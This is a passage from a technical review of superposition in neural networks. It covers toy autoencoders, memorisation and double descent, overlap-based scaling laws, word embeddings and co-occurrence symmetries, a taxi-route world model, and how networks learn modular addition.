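The two losses cross at p = 4/7, where the better arrangement switches and the second feature's direction jumps from length 0 to length 1. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the crossing moves down to p = 0.16. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found similarly sharp boundaries.

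In a wide layer with thousands of features, the change is gradual overall. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, used 10,000 equally frequent and equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow layers still gave some features full-length directions and the rest almost nothing, but even the narrowest stored more features than they had dimensions. As the layer got wider, the share of stored features rose continuously to 100%. The width needed to store them all grows roughly as k·log(d/k), where *k* is the average number of active features and *d* is the total number. Here that is about 265, up to a constant factor.

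### Regular shapes without meaning

To see how the stored features share space, Elhage and colleagues put 400 equally important features through 30 dimensions. They calculated each feature's share of a dimension by dividing |w_i|² by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all features, including itself. For the overlaps, they rescaled w_i to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. In the pentagon, the squared overlaps add up to 2.5, so each feature scores 2/5.

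As the features became sparser, the scores clustered at 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for an eight-cornered shape called a square antiprism. Each shape occupied its own dimensions, at right angles to the others, so a feature interfered only with others in its shape. The arrangements resemble those in the Thomson problem in physics, where electrons confined to a sphere push each other apart. Elhage and colleagues warn that such neat geometry may be partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

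The shapes are regular, but which features end up next to each other is arbitrary. Since the features are independent and identical, swapping the directions of any two leaves the loss unchanged, so the random starting weights must determine which features are neighbours. Regular geometry is therefore not evidence of structured superposition.

Arbitrary overlap is also harmful on average when a readout learns something new. Suppose a training step on feature *i* changes the answer for feature *j* by δ, which is proportional to their overlap. If the error for *j* was equally likely to be +1 or −1, its squared error after the step is (1 − δ)² or (1 + δ)², which averages 1 + δ². The helpful and harmful linear terms cancel, so the average squared error rises by δ², which is proportional to the square of the overlap.

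### Directions for examples instead of features

Elhage and colleagues generated new data at every step, so their networks could not memorise a training set. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of network on a fixed number of examples. They used 10,000 features and two dimensions, and rescaled every example to length one. Each feature was active in one example in a thousand, so an example had about ten active features and seldom shared any with another example.

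When the network was trained on few examples, the feature directions formed no regular shape, but the activations of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example. The network represented individual examples, instead of features, as directions.

Two dimensions are enough for this because a straight line can cut any single corner off a regular polygon. The biases place these lines so that an example's outputs are positive only at its own corner. But as the number of corners grows, the polygon has to get bigger to keep them apart. If the examples share no features, perfect recall requires each corner to be at least 1.2 from the centre with five examples, and about 22.5 with a hundred.

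Between roughly 700 and 5,000 examples, neither the examples nor the features formed a clean shape, and the test loss, averaged over four random training sets, rose to a peak. With about 5,000 examples or more, the network stored five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. More data made the network worse before making it better, which is called *double descent*. The test loss had similar bumps with wider layers.

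The two-dimensional network's loss peaked at about 1.01, barely above the loss of exactly 1 for a network that always outputs zeros. Even a network that had learned five of the 10,000 features could reconstruct very little of a new example, because those five account for about 0.05% of the signal. The experiment is much more informative about what a network stores than about how well real networks generalise.

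Two researchers replicated the main result in comments published with the paper. Marius Hobbhahn found the same shapes and the same peak with a tenth as many features. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but the middle one ran from about 100 examples to 20,000, and the test loss there reached 5,000. Neither Jermyn nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the difference.

Jermyn also tested two explanations of when the network switches from memorising examples to storing features. The evidence favoured the explanation that the network needs several examples of each feature, in different combinations, to tell it apart from the others. Across very different levels of sparsity, the switch came when each feature had appeared about ten times, although the pattern was less clean in wider layers. The other explanation was that weight decay ends memorisation by preventing the polygon from growing.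 Stronger weight decay should then have made the switch happen earlier, but it had no visible effect. Repeating a single example could partly reverse the switch. When one example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000, the network stored it alongside four features, in place of the fifth.

Networks can therefore use superposition to memorise as well as to generalise. Measuring how many directions a layer holds, or how much they overlap, is not enough to tell whether those directions represent features or individual examples. Henighan and colleagues suggest that language models may memorise passages of text in this way, because only one passage occurs at a time and so the passages cannot interfere. Image classifiers might memorise random labels on photographs similarly, since each label is also a fact about a single example, but these experiments did not include image classifiers.

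### Why the loss might fall as one over the width

In larger models, overlap may help explain *neural scaling laws*, the observation that the loss of language models falls roughly as a power of their size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derive such a law from the geometry of layers that represent more features than they have dimensions.

When two directions of length one are chosen at random in *m* dimensions, we can turn the axes so that one of them lies along the first axis. Their overlap is then the other direction's first coordinate. The squares of that direction's *m* coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/m. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√m in size, which is about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions.

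Arranging the feature vectors carefully cannot lower this average much. The total squared overlap across all d(d − 1) ordered pairs is at least d(d − m)/m, so the average is at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), which is close to 1/m when there are many more features than dimensions. If only feature *j* is active, the reading for feature *i* is wrong by ⟨w_i, w_j⟩, which adds the square of that overlap to the loss. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss.

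Liu and colleagues checked this in toy networks with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. They replaced weight decay with a term that pushes every feature's vector towards length one, so that the networks kept all their features. The loss fell as a power of the number of dimensions, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different distributions of feature frequency. With ordinary weight decay, the networks kept only the most frequent features. The loss then depended on the total frequency of the dropped features, and followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

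The 1/m law also fails when a few features are far more common than the rest. The loss then falls faster than 1/m, because the common features get more space and the rare ones crowd together. Guo and colleagues find that the law holds only above the width at which all features fit. Below that width, most of the loss comes from dropped features and depends only weakly on width. Above it, the loss also grows roughly as the square of the number of active features, which is consistent with interference between features.

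### The fit to language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same law in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as one feature, and took its direction from the output layer, which has one row of weights per token. The models have at least 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. Every token's row had a length well above zero, so these layers are in superposition by this measure.

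The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were too noisy for Liu and colleagues to fit a line. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^α, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The best-fitting α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1.

This agreement is suggestive, but the measurement covers only the output layer. A language model presumably has many features that are not tokens, such as a text's topic or tone, and the overlaps in its middle layers could behave differently. Wider models are also usually deeper, so a fit to width alone may include the effect of depth.

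Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, try to separate the two by adding terms for depth and training time:

loss = a/(training time)^(1/3) + b/width + c/depth + constant

The formula fits both the Pythia models and the published results for Chinchilla, another family of language models. However, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients, and they concede that the Pythia models cover too small a range of sizes to support firm conclusions about width and depth. The models they examined also have similar ratios of width to depth, which makes 1/width and 1/depth hard to tell apart. A more common explanation of scaling laws does not involve overlap. On this account, the frequencies of skills and facts follow a power law, models learn the common ones first, and the loss therefore follows a power law too. Liu and Gore think this may describe an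 earlier stage of training.

Even if interference explains the scaling law, it would not explain generalisation from limited data. The toy networks are trained on new examples at every step, so training loss and test loss are the same. The argument is about how accurately a layer of a given width can represent features that the network has had ample data and training to learn.

### A bottleneck that speeds up learning

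Random overlap can also help, at least for part of training. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a student network to copy a teacher that multiplies each of 1,024 features by a fixed positive number. A feature's frequency falls as a power of its rank. In the wide student, every feature has its own dimension. In the narrow student, a fixed random matrix W compresses the feature vector f into as few as 32 dimensions, a trainable matrix B acts on the result, and the output is ReLU(WᵀBWf + b).

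The wide student learns common features first and takes a very long time to learn the rare ones. With one realistic choice of frequencies, its loss falls as time to the power −0.09, so ten times as much training reduces it by only 19%. For the narrow student the power is about −1, and the same increase in training reduces the loss by about 90%. Chen and colleagues found nearly the same power for a range of frequencies, teachers and widths. After 1,000 units of training time, the wide student had learned about 400 features and barely started on the others, whereas the narrow one was learning all 1,024 in parallel.

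One training step shows how overlap can do this. Suppose that B starts at zero and only feature *i* is active, at strength 1, with teacher's coefficient a_i. Ignoring the ReLU and the bias, a step of size η changes B by η·a_i·w_i·w_iᵀ. If feature *j* is then active instead, its own output has changed by

η · a_i · ⟨w_i, w_j⟩²

The overlap is applied once on the way in and once on the way out, so it is squared and its sign disappears. Because all the teacher's coefficients are positive, the push is always in the right direction. Each push is small, averaging 1/m of the effect on feature *i* itself, but rare features receive many of them. With 512 dimensions and the frequencies above, the thousandth most common feature initially gets about 22 times as much push from other features as from its own appearances.

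So even random overlap can transfer useful learning between features, provided they all need similar treatment. If half the coefficients were negative, most of the pushes would cancel. The steps also create unwanted outputs for other features, which the ReLU and the bias have to suppress.

The narrow student's advantage is temporary. Its loss eventually levels off because it lacks the capacity to copy the teacher exactly, whereas the wide student's loss can fall to zero. The students also differ in more than width, since Chen and colleagues gave only the narrow student a ReLU and a bias. They report that the power of −1 appears only when both are present, and they have no full explanation for that value. Making the matrix W trainable left the power close to −1 and reduced the loss only slightly, so the value does not depend on W being fixed.

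They also analysed a simplified linear student in which groups of features share a direction completely. The student learns these features faster still, because each feature's examples train the whole group, but it can no longer tell the features in a group apart. Structured overlap would involve the same trade-off between learning features quickly and telling them apart.

### Whether both accounts can hold

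In the scaling argument, overlap is noise that a wider layer reduces. This is the opposite of the structured-superposition hypothesis, but both can be true if they apply to different pairs of features.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion pairs, and nearly all of them are unrelated, so an average over all pairs mostly measures noise. If every token had ten closely related tokens, each with an overlap of 0.5, they would add 10 × 0.25 / 50,000 = 0.00005 to the average squared overlap. In a layer of 1,000 dimensions, where chance alone gives 0.001, this is a 5% increase, which could easily be missed in noisy data. In a layer of 8,000 dimensions, it would be 40%. If related tokens keep their overlap as models get wider, the average should eventually stop falling as 1/m.

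The theory of Liu and colleagues allows for such pairs. They expand the loss of a language model in powers of the overlaps, which gives one term that depends on the sum of the overlaps and another that depends on the sum of their squares. For random directions, positive and negative overlaps cancel in the first term. They argue that language leaves a small positive remainder, because "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", which pulls their directions together. They set the remainder aside because they do not expect it to change with model size. It slightly raises the loss in their formula, but they do not consider whether it helps the model apply what it learns about cats to dogs.

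Researchers would have to follow individual pairs of features across models of different widths to separate the two kinds of overlap. As the models get wider, the overlaps of unrelated pairs should shrink towards zero, while those of related pairs should level off at a value set by the data. This result would show that some overlaps follow the data, but not that they pass learning from one feature to another. Toy networks whose features occur together are easier to start with, because researchers decide which pairs are related.

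## A word autoencoder whose features occur together

The toy networks described so far stored independent features, so it was arbitrary which ones overlapped. It is no longer arbitrary when features occur together. In one version of the experiment, four features formed two pairs whose members were always active together. The network had two dimensions and put the members of each pair at right angles, so only features from different pairs overlapped. A larger network, with two sets of ten features and ten dimensions, also gave the features within each set nearly orthogonal directions. Partners ended up side by side, at neighbouring corners of a hexagon, only when three pairs had to fit into two dimensions. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

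So the overlaps depend on the data, but not in the way the structured-superposition hypothesis would suggest. Related features got similar directions only when there was no better arrangement. This makes sense if overlap is only harmful, because two features interfere most when both are active, and partner features are always active together.

When the features were common, partners instead merged into a single direction. Merging began once each pair was active on more than about 5% of inputs, and above about 25% all three pairs had merged. The network then stored only the sum of each pair, losing the distinction between its members. Prieto and colleagues show that a milder form of this merging is useful for text, where the occurrences of thousands of words are correlated.

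### Two features in one dimension

Suppose that a layer with a single dimension represents two features, *a* and *b*, which each have mean 0 and variance 1 and have correlation ρ. If both features have the same direction, with length 1/√2, the activation is h = (a + b)/√2. The best linear estimate of either feature from h is then h/√2 = (a + b)/2.

For *a*, the error of this reading is (a − b)/2, which has variance (1 − ρ)/2. The reading therefore recovers a fraction

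1 − (1 − ρ)/2 = (1 + ρ)/2

of the variance of *a*, and by symmetry the same fraction for *b*. With uncorrelated features this is 0.5, and with ρ = 0.8 it is 0.9. The alternative is to store *a* alone and guess *b* from it, which recovers all of *a* and ρ² of *b*. At ρ = 0.8 that averages 0.82, so sharing the dimension is better.

The reading of *a* is the sum of its own signal, 0.5·a, and interference from *b*, 0.5·b. When both features equal 1, the reading is 1, and half of it comes from interference. This is *constructive interference*, meaning interference that moves a reading towards the true value.

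If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, both readings are 0.5, so *a* looks half as strong as it is and *b* looks half present although it is absent. The overlap that completed the pattern now produces a false positive. Switching on *b* alone would give the same activation, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases. Whether the overlap helps on balance depends on how often the features occur together.

Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of superposition by the decoder they need. A feature is in *linear superposition* if a linear decoder can recover it to the required accuracy despite the overlaps, and in *non-linear superposition* if only a non-linear decoder can. If the required accuracy is 0.9, the pair with ρ = 0.8 just qualifies as linear. Two independent features in one dimension do not, because the best linear score for both is 0.5. But Shi and colleagues note that a decoder with a ReLU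 can bring both scores close to 1 as the features become rarer. The pentagons and opposite pairs show this non-linear kind of superposition, in which the decoder filters out interference instead of using it.

### Ten thousand words in a narrow layer

To find out which kind appears with realistic data, Prieto and colleagues needed features that they knew in advance but whose correlations they had not invented, so they used words. From WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they took the 10,000 most frequent words after discarding very common ones such as prepositions. Each sample is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros showing which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained on about 1.6 million samples and validated on 180,000.

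The network is the autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues used, with words as the features, so the overlap matrix WᵀW can be computed directly from the weights.

Without the ReLU, the best network of this type performs *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the *m* directions along which the data vary most, called principal components, and projects every sample onto them. WᵀW is then that projection. If the data vary only along those *m* directions, the projection loses nothing, and the reading of each feature equals its true value f_i, measured from its average. Since the feature's own signal is |w_i|²·f_i, the rest must come from interference:

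interference on feature *i* = (1 − |w_i|²) · f_i

The interference is a fixed fraction of the quantity the network is trained to read. When a word's direction is short, most of its reading comes from other words. Real text varies along far more than a few hundred directions, but a limited number of them account for much of the variation, so the formula holds approximately. The ReLU and a negative bias can remove part of the remaining error.

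Weight decay is one of two pressures that push a network with a ReLU towards this solution. It penalises the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions. For a projection onto *m* dimensions, this sum is *m*. Filtering needs a length of about 1 for every stored feature, so its sum is about *d*, the number of features. In the two-feature example, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 when the features share a direction and 1 + 1 = 2 when they are stored in opposite directions. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the sum is 200 for projection and about 10,000 for filtering.

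The other pressure is a tight bottleneck, which makes interference harder to filter out. Suppose 100 other words are active and all directions are random and of length one. In 200 dimensions, the typical interference on a word is √(100/200), or about 0.7, not much smaller than the signal of 1. In 800 dimensions, it is about 0.35. Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete theory of when each solution predominates, and the two coexist in their trained networks.

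### Months, Christmas and the Beatles

In WikiText, January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the other months follow the same cyclic pattern. PCA on the raw data for the twelve month words places them in a circle in calendar order. The directions a 1,000-dimensional autoencoder learned for these words form the same circle. No two of these directions are orthogonal, yet a linear decoder recovered 98% of the months' variance, so the months are in linear superposition.

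Seasonal words point in similar directions to the months they occur with. When "Christmas" is the only active word, the network outputs about 0.2 for it instead of 1. When "December" is also active, it raises that output towards 1. If all twelve months occur without "Christmas", their contributions almost cancel because they point in all directions around the circle, so a passage that lists the months does not trigger a false "Christmas".

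"Beatles" is a more extreme case. The word is too rare for the network to give it a nearly separate direction, and when it is the only active word, the network barely reconstructs it. On validation text, however, the network recovers more than half the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. In 81% of the validation samples containing "Beatles", the reconstruction was better with the other words than without them. The negative bias suppresses false positives when the related words occur without "Beatles", but it also tends to make the network miss the word in an unusual context. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, the other words improved the reconstruction in every validation sample that contained it.

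These examples show constructive interference, but most of the recoverable words also depend on the ReLU. In a network with 800 dimensions, where recovering a word meant explaining half its variance, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 words presumably missed the threshold with either decoder. A word can benefit from both mechanisms, as "Beatles" does, so 522 is not the number of words that interference helps.

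Words can be positioned near others with related meanings even when the network reconstructs them poorly. Prieto and colleagues plotted only the words with less than 30% of their variance recovered, and these still formed clusters by meaning. In a network with 200 dimensions, the science words split further into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network reconstructed many of them only partly. Poorly recovered words are not strictly in superposition, since the definition requires that a decoder can recover them. They could still matter for transfer because, by the training-step formula, training a readout on one astronomy word will also change its output for the others, even if the layer's activations do not reliably distinguish them.

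The results do not seem specific to one dataset. Autoencoders trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, also produced clusters and calendar circles. A two-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network used in language models, produced them too when it learned to list the words that had occurred so far in a text. However, that task is close to reconstruction, whereas ordinary language models are trained to predict the next word.

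### The structure fades as the layer widens

Prieto and colleagues also trained autoencoders of increasing width on twelve artificial features whose correlations ran in a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle, as PCA would. With six to ten, it stored them in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU. With twelve, it gave each feature its own orthogonal direction, and the weights no longer reflected the circle in the data.

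The words behaved similarly, but different groups lost their structure at different widths. The months became nearly orthogonal at widths where the rarer Roman numerals were still in order. Clusters by meaning were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, and adding weight decay at 800 restored them.

This counts against one prediction from the scaling results, at least in autoencoders. If the data determined how much related features overlap, their overlaps should level off above zero as a layer gets wider, but here they vanish. They vanish because a network trained to reproduce its input does best by keeping every feature separate, and it uses correlations only to make up for a lack of room. Whether related features keep their overlap in a wide layer should therefore depend on what the network is trained to do.

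### Good reconstruction is not yet transfer

The word autoencoder supports the first two of the hypothesis's four claims, because its features overlap and the overlaps follow relations in the data. It does not test the other two, which would require, for example, training a readout on some months and testing it on the rest.

The experiment is also a weak test of generalisation. The validation samples come from the same articles as the training samples, and every run of 20 consecutive records forms a sample, so neighbouring samples share up to 19 records. If the split was random, nearly every validation sample overlaps heavily with samples in the training set.

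The overlaps could become a disadvantage on text from a new source. Prieto and colleagues note that interference lines up less well with the signal when the correlations in a test sample differ from those in training. For example, the network would still infer December from Christmas in text from a country where Christmas falls in another month. In the two-feature example, the reading (a + b)/2 recovers (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance, where ρ is now the correlation in the new data. A network that learned this reading at ρ = 0.8 recovered 90% of the variance in training, but it would recover only 50% if the features were independent in the new data, and 10% if their correlation were −0.8.

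This does not rule out positive transfer, since training a readout on December might still improve its answers for January. A network could benefit from this while its layer became less accurate, and a test of transfer would measure only the net effect of the two. Changing the correlations in the training data is one way to vary the overlaps deliberately.

### Overlaps that come from company

Word embeddings, which predate large language models, are a case where overlap does not depend on a shortage of room. An embedding model such as word2vec learns one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shapes these vectors form from a normalised co-occurrence score for words *i* and *j*:

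M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / (½·(P_ij + P_i·P_j))

Here P_i is the frequency of word *i*, and P_ij is how often *i* and *j* occur together. The score is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance would predict, about 0.67 for twice as often, and 1 for three times as often. The inner products of the learned vectors approximate these scores, and match them exactly if the matrix M meets a technical condition and the vectors have enough dimensions.

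Unlike the autoencoder, a wide embedding model has no reason to make January and February orthogonal, because it is trained partly to get their overlap right. Language models also predict words from other words, so they are probably closer to the embedding model in this respect.

The theory also explains the circle. Suppose the score for two months depends only on how many months apart they are. Each row of the twelve-by-twelve table is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the principal components of such a table are waves around the year. Because nearby months occur together more often, the wave with one cycle per year is the strongest. Its sine and cosine give each month two coordinates that place it on a circle. Faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. Karkada and colleagues use the same approach to derive an open, rippled curve for historical years and, for US states,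 patterns that vary slowly across the map. They found similar shapes in word embeddings and inside large language models.

In their most informative experiment, they took a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words from Wikipedia, deleted every entry that paired two months, and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out May, which has other meanings), and their overlaps closely matched the deleted entries. The information was still present in how the months co-occur with other words. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" and "hurricane" do the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

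Karkada and colleagues explain this robustness by the number of words involved. The seasonal pattern in the table grows with the number of words that depend on the time of year, whereas the deleted entries are always the same 144. Two words can therefore acquire related directions without occurring together, as long as they occur with the same other words. This goes somewhat beyond storing observed pairs, since the embeddings contain a relation between the months that is not directly present in the remaining data. It also means that trying to change the overlap between two words by removing the sentences that contain both may have almost no effect.

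The same approach works on data unrelated to the calendar. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other symmetries and test it on the chords in 371 Bach chorales. How often two chords occur near each other is roughly unchanged if both move up or down by the same interval, or if musical inversion swaps both between major and minor. A table of co-occurrence counts with these symmetries imposed accounts for 82% of the variation in the real table. They use the symmetry to predict that the chord vectors form two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, ordered by fifths. The predicted vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with those learned from the chorales.

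In ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, the cosine was 0.91. However, Storan and colleagues calculated the prediction from the model's own overlap matrix instead of from the music. The result shows that the model's chords have the expected symmetry, but it is weaker evidence that the symmetry came from the training data's statistics.

Co-occurrence may not be the whole explanation either. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, studied how sequence models store individual facts that link two entities. The models learned an arrangement that related all the entities, including those that never occurred together in training, rather than just a lookup table of the pairs they had seen. This arrangement reduced the hard problem of following a chain of several links to a single step. The researchers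 argue that the usual pressures from the training task, the architecture and the optimiser do not straightforwardly explain the arrangement, which appeared even when it was more complex than the lookup table. A shortage of room is therefore unlikely to be the only reason related things end up with related directions.

### Overlaps that follow what comes next

When a network learns its own features, some overlaps may reflect relations between the features, while others may arise only because the network has to fit many features into few dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls these *structural* and *incidental* interference, and proposes a way to find groups of interacting features from the weights. The method uses the matrix WWᵀ, which does not depend on how the features are numbered, and divides the layer into the matrix's eigenspaces, which are sets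 of directions that the matrix stretches by the same factor. Features in different eigenspaces have zero overlap. The paper proves that if the features' shares of a dimension add up to the full number of dimensions, every feature lies in exactly one eigenspace. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 toy features, the shares added up to roughly the number of dimensions.

The toy features were independent, however, so these groups reflect only packing. Ivanov and colleagues also acknowledge checking the condition only in toy models. The method would have trouble with the word autoencoder too. In the ideal PCA solution, WWᵀ stretches every direction by a factor of 1, so all 10,000 words share one eigenspace and the method finds no groups, even though the months form a circle and related words cluster.

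More direct evidence comes from a transformer that learned to predict the next turn of simulated taxi rides, which were random walks through Manhattan. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) estimated a direction for each of 4,516 intersections by averaging one layer's activations at that intersection and subtracting the overall average. The layer has 1,600 dimensions, but 244 of them contain 90% of the variance among these directions. The average absolute cosine between two intersections' directions was 0.073, compared with 0.020 for random directions, so the directions overlap much more than a shortage of dimensions requires.

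Directions for intersections with the same legal moves tend to overlap. Beckmann and colleagues grouped the intersections by their legal moves, which gave 104 groups, and 91% of the directions were closer to the average of their own group than to that of any other. This figure is somewhat inflated because each average includes the intersection being tested. On a stricter measure, 61% of intersections had the same legal moves as their single nearest neighbour. Location on the map also mattered, but less.

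A taxi is never at two intersections at once, so these overlaps cannot come from features that are active together. Features that exclude each other tended to point in opposite directions in the toy networks, but many of them point in similar directions here because they lead to the same predictions. This kind of relation may be more useful for transfer, since the training-step formula implies that overlap helps when two features need the same correction.

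Beckmann and colleagues, however, measured protection against mistakes. Noise sometimes makes the wrong intersection the most active one. In the harmless cases, the wrong intersection's direction typically had a cosine of 0.65 with the right one's, and the two intersections allowed the same moves, so the next turn was still legal. In one type of harmful case, the typical cosine was 0.38 and the intersections shared only a third of their moves. Deleting the wrong intersection's contribution in those cases removed 55% of the probability of an illegal move. Overlap therefore partly caused the errors, even though the grouping limited their consequences. Of the rides much longer than those in training, 8.5% included an illegal move.

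The grouping appeared early in training, before the network could reliably tell individual intersections apart. As localisation improved, the directions spread out and the grouping weakened somewhat but did not disappear. One would expect this order if the network first learned rules for whole groups and then separated their members, but the experiment did not measure whether training on one intersection improved predictions at another.

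As with the chimpanzee and the gorilla, a shared feature could explain the same pattern. Two intersections that allow a turn north might both activate the same "north is legal" feature, along with something specific to each place. A linear readout that learned to identify legal moves from 80% of the intersections was almost perfect on the other 20%, which fits this explanation well.

A regular shape does not always come from features that occur together. Networks that learn modular addition also arrange numbers in circles, although every pair of numbers is equally common in their training data.

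## Modular addition: generalising with little superposition

Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as on a clock. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. A network learning addition modulo a prime number *p* receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. It trains on some of the p² pairs and has to predict the sums for the rest. Researchers know in detail how networks solve this task, so they can check whether the solution needs superposition.

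### A long delay, then a rule

Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) trained networks on small tables of this kind. They found that a network can fit its training examples perfectly but fail on the other examples until much later in training. This delayed generalisation is known as *grokking*. Networks given smaller training sets needed more training to generalise.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly got every training pair right, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training set, then rose to nearly 100%. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared.

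They then worked out the algorithm. The network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. Modulo 7, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2.

The network represents each position by its cosine and sine, and combines two positions using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

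and a similar one for the sine. For 5 and 4, this gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°. The attention and neuron layers compute the products. Each possible answer then gets a score, the cosine of the angle between its own position and the position of the sum.

On a single circle, the right answer's neighbours score almost as well. The network therefore uses several circles, and on circle *k* it multiplies every angle by *k*. The scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7 add up as follows:

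| Possible answer | Circle 1 | Circles 1 and 2 | Circles 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With a single circle, the best wrong answer modulo 113 would score 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, which need ten directions in a layer of 512 neurons. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Removing them raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

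Other architectures use more circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer networks without attention use every available frequency, which for a prime *p* means (p − 1)/2 circles and p − 1 directions. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues found all 11 circles for p = 23 in a network with 512 neurons. Each neuron handled only one circle, and many neurons handled the same circle. Each neuron's output was noisy, but most of the noise cancelled when the network added the outputs together. This is close to the opposite of superposition, since the network has far more neurons than features.

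### Circles that the computation needs

Unlike the circle of months, the number circles cannot come from some inputs occurring together more often than others. Prieto and colleagues explain them by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A *presence-coding* feature is a discrete property, such as "this word is *cat*", that a linear classifier can detect. A *value-coding* feature is a quantity, such as a coordinate or a cosine, that a linear readout can recover. If a network uses the cosine and sine of an angle and represents each along its own direction, the numbers form a circle when plotted along those two directions, even if no two inputs are correlated.

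They tested this on addition modulo 113 and on a map task. In the map task, a network received two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and had to say in which of eight compass directions one lay from the other. This requires the cities' coordinates, and a linear readout fitted to some cities recovered 98% of the variance in the positions of others. Prieto and colleagues then removed parts of each network's embedding, the layer that stores a vector for each number or city:

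| Directions left in the embedding | Accuracy, addition modulo 113 | Accuracy, map task |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 97.94% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.99% | 93.16% |
| All except the value-coding directions | 3.11% | 22.43% |

The addition network's accuracy fell by six points when only the value-coding directions were kept and the rest, more than 90% of the dimensions, were replaced with their averages. So the other directions contribute a little. Without the value-coding directions, accuracy was not far above the 0.9% expected from guessing.

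Multiplication is further evidence that the computation determines the circle. The powers of 3 modulo 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat, so multiplying two of these numbers means adding their positions in the list, counting from zero. For example, 5 and 4 are at positions 5 and 4, which add up to 9, or 3 modulo 6. The number at position 3 is 6, which is 5 × 4 modulo 7. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 learned a rearrangement of this kind. Earlier analyses missed it because they looked for the order that suits addition. The numbers are the same in both tasks, so the difference in order comes from the operation.

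Whether these networks avoid superposition depends on what counts as a feature. As with the chimpanzee and the gorilla, the same activations fit two descriptions. If the features are "is 5", "is 6" and so on, then 113 of them share about ten dimensions, and a decoder can still tell them apart because each number is a corner of a polygon. That meets the definition of superposition, and the overlaps are regular.

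The value-coding description is better supported. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons, each with a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle, and the loss rose by only 3%. The last column of the first table gives another reason. The overlap between two numbers is a sum of the same cosines, so if the network uses every circle at equal size, all pairs of different numbers have the same overlap. The algorithm still works then, even though neighbouring numbers no longer have more similar directions than distant ones. The network that He and colleagues describe is close to this case. A network generalises from one pair to the others through the sines and cosines they share.

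### Counting effective features

These analyses depend on knowing the algorithm. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a measure for networks whose features are unknown. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each feature's share p_i of the total activation over many inputs. The number of *effective features* is

F = exp(H), where H = −(the sum of p_i · ln p_i over all features)

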